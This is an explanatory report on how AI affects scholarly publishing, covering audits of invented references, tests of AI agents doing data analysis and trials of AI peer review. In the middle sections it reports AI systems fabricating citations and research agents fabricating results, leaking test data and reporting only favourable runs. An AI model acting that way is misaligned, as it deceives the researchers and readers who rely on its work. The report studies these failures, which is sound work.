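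A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found far more invented references. It checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in the three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed biomedical papers. (Four of its six authors also worked on the 2025 preprint study.) The team searched for each cited title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases, so the team measured the failure rate before LLMs and counted only the excess as invented.

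| Archive | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for PubMed Central in that month is twice what the *Lancet* audit found there in three years. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* team left out references without a PubMed identifier, the catalogue number of a biomedical paper. An invented paper has no such number unless an LLM attaches one from another paper, so this rule probably excluded most of the invented references. The team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually invented (91%, according to Topaz), but not how many invented references it had missed. Its count is best treated as a minimum.

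The larger estimate could be too high, because if real references became harder to find after 2022 for some other reason, it would count the missing ones as invented. An analysis by *Nature* that NZ Optics mentions suggested that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references, which is closer to the second audit's estimate than to the first's. Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

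Neither audit proves that LLMs caused the rise, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both its timing and the pattern across papers and fields. Topaz also named paper mills and weak checks at journals as possible contributors, but paper mills were active long before 2024. The delay between ChatGPT's release and the rise fits too, since biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also report that papers whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing had more invented references, as did fields where LLM use was higher.

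Most affected papers contain one or two invented references, although Topaz's team found a paper on surgery in which 18 of 30 references were false. Affected papers tend to have inexperienced authors. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, but by 2025 they were publishing about as much. This is consistent with newcomers adding to the rise in submissions.

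In papers with invented references, both the invented and the genuine references tended to credit researchers who were already prolific and highly cited, which complicates the evidence of wider reading. The results may differ because some authors use an LLM carefully to find neglected work and others accept whatever famous names it offers.

An invented reference misleads anyone who relies on it, even though it doesn't make the paper's results false. This is a particular problem in review articles, which doctors use when writing treatment guidelines. In the *Lancet* audit, reviews had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews cite more papers, which may explain some or all of that gap.

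Computer-science conferences have similar problems. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe checked every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology and found invented references in nearly 300. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. An analysis cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) covered 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and two-thirds of the references were complete fabrications.

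### What gets past the checks

All the papers in the *Lancet* audit had passed peer review, so it covered only errors that journals had missed. Manuscripts rejected by journals are harder to study, but the second audit had access to 30,981 that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted preprints. The moderators rejected manuscripts for other faults, which kept out many invented references even though they weren't checking references systematically. Still, Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects.

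Peer review did little better. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure somewhat understates how many false references journals catch, because it leaves out manuscripts that journals such as *Cyberpsychology* reject for having them.

Reviewers don't usually look up every reference, and they had little reason to when invented ones were rare. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a scan in which GPTZero, which sells AI-text detectors, found 50 ICLR submissions with invented references that reviewers hadn't flagged.

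More selective journals are only partly protected from invented references. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by impact had markedly fewer of them and the bottom tenth had markedly more, with no steady trend among the rest. The prestigious journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary in July 2026 after its editors noticed references they couldn't verify. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"), report that the commentary's authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed numbers and asked it to turn them into formatted references, a clerical task that many careful people would consider safe. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references were untraceable.

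In the same article, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that the journals check references with automated tools and had found no invented ones in their published papers. If that is right, it supports Thorp's view that extra checking protects a journal, and suggests that software can largely handle this particular problem. But when Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected published papers.

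Nobody has a comparable count of subtler errors, such as citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim. These citations are harder to detect than citations of papers that don't exist, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues think they are more common.

### Whether AI is less honest than people

Some critics claim that AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as data analysis on their own, are more likely than people to invent sources or pick favourable data.

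The claim about invented sources looks right when someone simply asks an LLM for references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested 2,736 references that the model supplied on orthopaedic treatments and found that 7.1% were invented and only half were correct in every detail. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found a higher rate for an older model, which invented 19.9% of 176 references on mental health, though the two tests covered different subjects. The older model's rate was 6% for depression, which is heavily studied, and nearly 30% for two less familiar conditions.

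No study has set people the same task, but the *Lancet* audit's rate for 2023 was about one made-up reference per 100,000 checked. Even if the audit missed 95% of them, the true rate would be one in 5,000, compared with one in 14 for ChatGPT-5. Authors do sometimes make up references, but the ethics paper *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* says there were no known reports of this. An agent that looks up each paper before citing it should do much better than a chatbot that answers from memory.

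The evidence on picking favourable data is more mixed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested two systems that conduct machine-learning research automatically, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that the systems chose easier benchmarks, let test data leak into training and selected results after seeing them. According to NDTV, Kasirzadeh's colleague Shah said the systems also fabricated results when experiments went badly, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome.

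By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and model outputs from two projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents reported selectively in up to 100% of analyses in one setting and refused to do so in another. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that much of this evidence rests on the judgement of a few experts or a single LLM. None of these studies gave people the same work for comparison.

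Two studies from 2026 use the same human comparison, dozens of research teams that had earlier analysed identical survey data to see whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it lowered support.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the data to AI agents and assigned each one a side. They did not tell the agents to get a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views, but the gap in statistical significance was about nine times the human one. The two sides' results were almost identical at first and diverged over the ten rounds, as each agent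 kept trying the kinds of models its assigned belief suggested. Choosing which model to report widened the gap further.

For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each with neutral instructions and 20 times each with a stated belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief didn't change either agent's average estimate, whereas human teams with anti-immigration views had reported somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams.

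The difference may come from the set-up. Miao's agents had to search through 100 models and report one, which gives a prior belief many chances to influence the result. Alizadeh's agents reported all their models and then drew a conclusion.

When Alizadeh's team instead told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%. Claude Code's increase came mostly from not setting a rule in advance for what would count as support. The team didn't give people the same instruction, so the result can't show that an agent is more compliant than a junior researcher whose boss wants a certain answer.

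People also selected results before agents could help them. Miao's team used agents to map the range of defensible analyses and found that 13.5% of the human teams' results fell in the most extreme 5% of that range. Some of those teams may have used unusual but honest methods.

On this evidence, agents aren't reliably more biased than people when they analyse data, and they were less biased in one of the two comparisons. The human data come from a single question, so the answer could differ in a laboratory science. But a study covered in Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (2025) found that AI summaries overstated the scope of research far more often than the original authors or expert reviewers did, though the models it tested are now old.

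For journals, the price of an analysis may matter more than the agent's honesty. Each of Miao's analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so an author could order 20 for about $34 and submit the most convenient one. Reviewers would have trouble noticing. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked at each of 40 of the agents' analyses, and a majority found no major error in 31, including some that reached opposite conclusions. To catch this, a journal would have to ask for a record of every analysis the agent ran and have someone read it.

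## Tests of AI as a checker and reviewer

AI could do some of the checking that it has created for journals. This would work only if AI found faults reliably and people spent less time dealing with its reports than they now spend checking. Most experiments so far have tested the quality of AI reviews, and there is little evidence on whether they save people time.

### Feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

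The machine-learning conference ICLR tried using an LLM to improve human-written reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe a system that read each review along with the paper and sent suggestions to the reviewer. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, but it didn't add criticisms of its own. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, an LLM. The system pointed out that the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

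The team randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. This assigned 22,467 reviews to get feedback and 22,364 to serve as controls. The system sent suggestions on 18,946 of the reviews assigned to get feedback, an hour after the reviewer submitted each one. It classified 2,692 others as already good enough, and its suggestions for the remaining 829 failed automatic quality tests. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and authors never saw it.

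Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The first figure leaves out reviews that the system classified as needing no feedback, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Based on Thakkar and colleagues' count of revisions, reviewers revised about 22% of all reviews in the feedback group. That is about 13 percentage points more than in the control group, so the feedback prompted changes to roughly one review in eight.

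Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The team had chosen reviews whose writers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this result applies to the cases where the feedback worked best. The average effects were small. Reviews in the feedback group grew by 14 more words than those in the control group, and authors' replies to them were 48 words longer. The feedback made no clear difference to how many papers the conference accepted.

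Thakkar and colleagues counted edits and words but give no figures for reviewers' time. The longer reviews and replies suggest that the feedback made slightly more work for everyone. Each set of suggestions took the system about a minute to produce and cost about 50 cents. No data show how long reviewers spent on the suggestions, but if they took two minutes to read each set, and those it prompted to revise took another ten, the trial would have used about 1,100 hours of their time. Every reviewer still had to write a review, so the system had no obvious way to save them time.

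### Claude against paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, Harvard researchers King and Worthington (2026) tested whether AI could write the review itself. They used 124 papers that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and authors and former editors thought highly of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

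A model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared the reviews in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. No human review won overall. An AI judge may prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington also asked three former editors of leading journals to compare ten pairs each, without telling them that an AI had written one review in each pair. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*).

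The 30 choices seem to cover only ten papers. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reports that the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time, which can only be calculated if they judged the same pairs of reviews. It also reports that one editor never chose a human review. Together these figures imply that most of the editors preferred the AI review for nine of the ten papers. That is a clear win for the AI reviews, but with so few papers the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. GPT-5.5 always chose the AI review, so its 87% agreement with the editors is just the share of their choices that favored the AI review, 26 out of 30. Xinzhiyuan found it remarkable that this was higher than the editors' agreement with each other.

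The editors read the reviews without the papers, so they could judge which review was clearer, more specific and more likely to help an author, but not whether its criticisms were true. A confident complaint that a paper failed to test an alternative explanation would look just as good if the paper had included that test. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, makes this objection and adds that AI judges tend to evaluate work the way AI reviewers do. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also calls the study's method flawed.

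King and Worthington tested accuracy separately. A model compared individual statements in the reviews with the manuscript and counted a statement as wrong only if the manuscript directly contradicted it. According to Xinzhiyuan, 15.9% of the checks on human reviewers' statements found an error, compared with 5.5% of the checks on Claude's. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. The version of Claude with web search cited 651 identifiable sources, all of which existed.

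This is much better evidence of correctness than the editors' choices, and it counts against the idea that AI reviews are full of invention. But it measures only how accurately a reviewer read the paper. A review could describe a clinical trial accurately and still overlook a badly chosen control group. Also, 37% of Claude's reviews contained at least one wrong statement, compared with 64% of the human reviews, so an editor couldn't have passed Claude's reviews on unread.

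Other comparisons have had mixed results. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, mentions two from the same year. For 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. Li cites a study in which authors, who know their own papers well, rated human reviews better than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

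The Harvard comparison also tested AI on only one of peer review's two jobs, helping authors improve their papers, and not on helping editors decide what to publish. RapidPeer tells its experts to help the author and not to dwell on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. The result therefore supports using AI to improve a draft, although King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers got better after revision.

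### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to the selection process for its 2026 meeting. It received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation.

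The system assessed a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, running code to check calculations and searching the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All the reviews were ready in less than a day and cost under $1 each. People inspected early results and followed up on reviews that another automated check had flagged.

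In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2, was for spotting technical errors. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Taking part was voluntary, and respondents knew which review was the AI's, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the ratings in either direction.

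The committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. About 47% said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

AAAI did not replace any human reviewers, so the pilot only added reading. Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and made extra work. If two people spent 15 minutes apiece on each AI review, the reading took about 11,500 hours in total, while generating the reviews cost less than $23,000. Some of that reading was presumably worthwhile, but Biswas and colleagues do not report how many hours it took.

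A purpose-built system like AAAI's differs from a reviewer pasting a manuscript into a chatbot. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. After LLMs arrived, reviews became longer and more fluent, with less attention to originality and to whether others could replicate the work. The change was stronger in reviews that showed signs of LLM help. AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* similarly contained less discussion of data.

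### Finding known errors

Researchers can test a reviewer without relying on opinions by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewer finds. Biswas and colleagues did this with 783 altered versions of papers from the previous AAAI conference. The AAAI system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for an LLM given a single prompt. The AAAI system did worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 45%. Its stage that specialised in significance had found 53%, but the final review left some of these out.

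Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 recent machine learning preprints. Twelve AI systems, including the team's own Skepthical, then reviewed the papers. Skepthical runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and retrieves cited papers to see whether they support the claims.

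| Type of error | Best detection rate, astrophysics | Best detection rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| General, such as contradictions between sections | 82% | 84% |
| Misreported sources | 47% | 60% |

No single system achieved all of these rates. Skepthical found the most errors overall in astrophysics (71%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most in machine learning (81%). When both were given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small models that other developers had trained to review papers found almost nothing. The AI reviewer a journal buys could therefore be anywhere from very good to nearly useless at finding errors.

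The low scores for misreported sources matter because such errors are probably more common than invented references. In astrophysics, Skepthical scored 47%, ahead of the next-best system's 27%, apparently because it always looked up the cited papers, but it still missed half of the errors.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues had the systems review clean copies of the same papers and checked each definite criticism. For most systems, fewer than 10% were false. But a review usually contains several criticisms. If each review had eight, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, 57% of sound papers would receive at least one false criticism. The test also excluded tentative or debatable points, which authors and editors still have to read. Only one of 11 earlier systems and benchmarks the team surveyed had fully measured false alarms on clean papers, and it was not the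 AAAI pilot.

CMU Paper Reviewer's developers compared it with two public rivals on 78 papers, and the results show how much false alarms can vary between tools. The table gives the developers' figures for precision, the share of a tool's criticisms that were good. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Tool | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Poor criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
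| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 7.9 |

An editor using the third tool would have to discard about eight poor criticisms per paper, while one using the first would rarely find any. A tool that makes fewer criticisms may also miss more faults, so a journal has to choose whether it would rather deal with poor criticisms or missed faults.

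Some of the highest detection rates come from medicine. A study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 LLMs clinical trial reports with 14 types of methodological error, the Russian science magazine N + 1 reported in October 2026. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the most. Human reviewers found about 27%. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers, the team also used trials published in 2026.

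The human figure comes from an earlier study of 607 reviewers, who were reviewing normally and had no reason to hunt for a set number of planted faults. A reviewer who spots a fatal flaw may also stop listing smaller ones. These differences probably exaggerate the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. The scores also don't count false alarms, so a model that objected to everything would do well.

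Planted errors may be easier to find than those scientists make by accident. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) avoids this problem by using 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, with 29 real errors in their equations or proofs. The papers' own authors had missed these errors, as had other readers in many cases. A single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found more than half of them. Google's tool, which uses more computation on each paper, found 90%.

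Authors can also try to influence AI reviewers, so a high score on honest papers doesn't guarantee the same performance on all submissions.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Establishing that a result is correct can take much less work in mathematics. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

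An author using Lean writes out the theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, so nobody has to read the proof line by line. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a student or an AI, and the quality of the surrounding prose doesn't affect it.

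People still have to check that the file states the right theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. If the file had defined zeta incorrectly, or had assumed the conclusion as an extra axiom, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of something else. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, and Lean can list every axiom the proof relies on. The checking people do depends mostly on the length of the statement, so a proof can be a thousand times longer without taking experts much longer to verify.

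A journal would still need people to judge whether a theorem is new, interesting and understandable. Many AI-generated proofs also lack a complete Lean version. When OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, only some of the proofs were in Lean, according to N + 1. Mathematicians have to read the others or wait for someone to translate them into Lean.

Software can't fully check the conclusion of a clinical trial, because that conclusion depends on events outside the paper. Suppose a trial reports that 60 of 100 patients recovered on a new drug and 45 of 100 on a placebo. Software can confirm that the difference is 15 percentage points and that chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. It can detect whether another table gives a different number of patients. But it can't verify from the paper that the 200 patients existed, that doctors assigned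 them at random, or that nurses judged recovery the same way in both groups.

Someone who invents data carefully can make all the numbers agree. Detecting this in a clinical trial means examining patient records, visiting the hospital or running the trial again, which is slow and expensive. Even a new trial wouldn't settle the matter as a mathematical proof does, because two honest trials of the same drug can disagree by chance. Field studies can be even harder to check. An ecologist who counted birds on an island last spring can share the notes and photographs, but nobody can go back and repeat that count.

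*Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a project that audits published trials for these problems. Its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines had cited the flawed trials. An audit like this can show that a trial report is wrong, but a report that passes may still be wrong.

Many papers fall between these extremes. If a study analyses public data and the authors share their code, an AI agent can rerun the analysis in minutes. This checks whether the code produces the reported numbers, but not whether the data are sound or whether the authors tried 20 other analyses first. The high detection rates in the planted-error tests are for faults that a reader can find in the text or by comparing it with other documents, so they can't be assumed to apply to faults in data collection.

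### Better reviews and fewer hours

The experiments give good reason to think AI can improve reviews. It finds errors that people miss, and at ICLR it prompted reviewers to be more specific. Whether it also reduces the work depends mostly on whether an AI review replaces a human one.

Suppose a reviewer spends five hours on a report, and the editor and authors spend two hours between them reading and answering it. Adding an AI review that also takes two hours to read and answer increases the work by two hours per paper. Replacing the human review with the AI review saves five hours, and the editor no longer has to send the four or five invitations it now typically takes to get one review. But if the AI review is so long that reading and answering it takes eight hours, replacing the human review adds an hour of work overall.

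Long AI reviews could create extra work for authors. Li describes seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper under review. Journals normally require authors to answer every point, whereas the AAAI authors could ignore the AI review. Li searched for studies of how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle under realistic conditions and found none.

The studies that measured time mostly measured how long the AI took. The AAAI system produced all its reviews in less than a day, and the models in the clinical-trial test took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per review. Neither figure includes the time people spend on the results. The ICLR trial and the Harvard comparison don't report staff or reviewer hours either.

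The journal *NEJM AI* has a process that combines human and AI review and handles selected papers within seven days, according to the newsletter Scalene. That is much faster than journals that take months, but a faster turnaround doesn't necessarily mean less work. Editors could achieve it by giving a few promising papers priority, and the people involved might work just as many hours in a shorter period.

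A trial that measured hours would need to randomly assign manuscripts to review with or without AI, and log the time that staff, editors, reviewers and authors spent on each. It would also need to check the quality of the decisions, since a journal can save time by checking less. It would be hard to keep people in the control group from using AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on LLM use that the machine-learning conference ICML ran in 2026. Xinzhiyuan reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers whom the conference had told not to use AI admitted using it. When people in the control group use AI, the comparison understates any time that AI saves or adds.

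### Whether the extra work is temporary

Zhao's main objection to Thorp was that the problems AI causes are early ones that will pass. The error-detection tests support him better than his own examples of Wikipedia and the early internet did. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, which tested LLMs on a reporting checklist for clinical trials, concluded that they could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method. Less than a year later, the best model in Rust's study found 99% of the errors. The tasks were different, so the two results don't measure how fast models improved, but they make it risky to assume that today's weaknesses will last.

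Better software also weakens Thorp's premise that a person has to interpret every flag. If one program flags two numbers in a paper as inconsistent, another can check them. An LLM can search for a reference that seems not to exist before anyone contacts the author. For faults like these, people could end up checking only a small number of disputed cases.

But submissions are growing too. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, reports that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. To keep its total workload the same, the journal would have to cut the time spent on each paper by 68%. Even a tool that halved that time would leave the journal's staff and volunteers working over 50% more than before.

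Authors can use the same checkers before they submit, which might reduce the work that reaches journals. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Turner explains that the editor would then compare that review with a second AI review from a private prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases. This could save reviewers a lot of time, because most papers would no longer need them. It would also shift work to authors, whose hours would be easy to overlook, and encourage them to write whatever satisfies the official prompt.

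Nobody has yet shown that such a system works at an ordinary journal. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) argues for building AI into journals' review process, but says that finding a good design and predicting its effects will take substantial experimentation. Journals will have to pay for those experiments, and run the old process alongside the new one, before they save anything. Even if the extra work is temporary, lasting five years for example, journals will have to budget for it and volunteers will have to do it in their spare time.

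The objection is strongest for invented references, inconsistent numbers and proofs that authors can write in Lean, because software can check these automatically. It is weakest for trials and field studies, because AI makes it easier to write a plausible report of an experiment that never took place, and reading the report more carefully can't establish whether it did. Unless journals get access to instrument records or other evidence from outside the paper, they will need people to investigate these cases even if AI reviewers become excellent.

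## What editors, reviewers and authors report

Few of those experiments recorded how long anyone spent on a paper. Surveys and personal accounts provide some of that information, but the large surveys mostly measure whether people expect AI to help or harm.

### Surveys of opinion

In 2024 the physics publisher IOP Publishing surveyed 3,046 researchers in the physical sciences, asking among other things what impact "open-source generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT" would have on peer review (*AI and Peer Review 2025*, 2025). In 2025, 348 researchers completed a similar IOP survey, according to UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review*. That same year Cambridge University Press asked more than 3,000 researchers about AI's effect on research publishing as a whole. Times Higher Education's *Low-quality and AI-generated papers 'could overwhelm publishing'* (2025) reports how their answers split.

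| Survey | Effect on | Positive | Negative | Neutral, unsure or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOP Publishing, 2024 | Peer review | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| IOP Publishing, 2025 | Peer review | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Cambridge University Press, 2025 | Research publishing | 18% | 53% | 29% |

IOP concluded from the fall in neutral answers that opinion was polarising. But the 2024 survey was about peer review in general, with only two questions on AI, while the 2025 survey was entirely about AI. People with no strong view of AI are less likely to finish a questionnaire about it, so the neutral share could have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

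The Cambridge respondents were much more pessimistic, possibly because they were asked a broader question. A physicist could expect AI to improve reviews and still expect it to overwhelm journals with weak papers. Thorp similarly takes a more favorable view of AI's effects on his own journals than on the wider literature.

More reviewers seem to be using AI. Digital Scholarship's *Reviewers Increasingly Divided on the Use of Generative AI in Peer Review* (2025) reports that 32% of respondents to IOP's 2025 survey had used it to help with their reviews. IOP forbids this, though some of the 32% may have done it for other publishers. Respondents were less keen on AI when their own papers were under review: 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used it to write the report, and 42% if a reviewer used it only as an aid.

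A survey of roughly 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers found a higher figure, with more than half having used AI for peer review, up from 24% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). The share was 77% in China and 31% in North America, so the overall figure depends heavily on where the respondents work. A sample split evenly between those two places would give 54%, while one with four researchers in North America for every one in China would give 40%.

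Self-selection can distort the results further. Suppose a publisher emails 10,000 researchers, of whom 2,000, or 20%, have had a bad experience with AI in publishing. If 10% of those 2,000 reply but only 3% of the others do, the publisher gets 440 replies, 45% of them from people with a bad experience. Emailing 100,000 people would produce the same 45%, so a larger sample doesn't remove the distortion.

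*FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asks about changes to the review process and format of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The survey is still under way and follows a lively discussion at the conference's November business meeting. The organisers warn people not to expect anonymity and compare the survey to a show of hands, so someone who writes papers mostly with AI might prefer to keep quiet. The organisers are open about this and don't treat the survey as a vote.

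None of these headline results concerns the hours people spend on each manuscript. In April 2026, two political communication scholars, Neyazi and Lawrence, brought together 20 journal editors, who discussed reviewer recruitment, editorial workload and generative AI. The discussion shows what editors worry about, but a survey testing Thorp's claim would have to ask how many hours people spend on each manuscript now and how many they spent in 2022, and many would be guessing about 2022.

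### A rejected author, an editor and a reviewer

A journal that refused a paper by the computational biologist Stephen Turner for lack of reviewers told him that it was trying to increase its reviewing capacity. The passage he quotes from its letter doesn't mention AI. Turner himself linked the shortage to AI, arguing that it now takes almost no effort to produce a paper that at least looks serious.

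Turner is also a reviewer, and journals are short of reviewers. He had reviewed 13 manuscripts in six months for *PLOS Computational Biology* alone and was turning down more requests than ever. Other journals' statistics would count those refusals as declined invitations, with nothing to connect them to the rejection of his own paper. His paper was already public as a preprint, so the rejection delayed its peer review but didn't keep it from readers.

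Anna Wexler, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania and edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace that AI gives articles a "gloss", so they sound better although the underlying argument "isn't quite there" (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026). *LLMs and the work of science* (Bresnahan, 2026) summarises her earlier essay in *The Atlantic*, which says that finding the weaknesses takes time, editors pass much of that work to overwhelmed reviewers, and some reviewers then turn to AI for help.

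That is the lost-signal argument from someone who faces the problem directly, but it doesn't match the records of *Organization Science*, whose editors desk-rejected the papers with the most AI-written text far more often than the rest. The subject may explain the difference. An editor of a management journal can glance at the data and methods, but a bioethics paper may consist entirely of its argument, which an editor has to follow to find the gap. Wexler's journal could settle the matter by recording how long its editors take to reach a first decision.

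In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), the political scientist Kevin Munger reports that, within two months, three reputable journals each asked him to review a paper he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, and none would do more than let him raise the matter in his review. Some replied that their publisher had ruled out formal enforcement.

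Munger identified the AI text by its style and doesn't mention running a detector on the three papers, so he may have been wrong about some of them. The editors might also describe the exchanges differently. If he is right, a journal's count of disclosed AI use is a poor measure of how much its authors use AI, and the rule disadvantages only honest authors.

He proposes desk-rejecting more papers for bad prose, whether or not AI wrote it. He guesses that finding reviewers, collecting their reports and reaching a first decision takes an editor 20 times as long as a desk rejection. On that guess, an editor who gets 100 papers and sends out 30 does as much work as someone desk-rejecting 670. Sending out only 20 cuts that to 480, or by 28%, and saves reviewers' time as well. But editors may also reject good research by people who write badly, with or without AI.

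Munger adds that he has become much less willing to review for editors who pass such papers on to him. ScholarOne's figures show how many invitations researchers decline, but not why. If many reviewers react as he does, weak screening before peer review would drive away the reviewers a journal needs for its good papers, and inviting more of them would only use up their goodwill faster.

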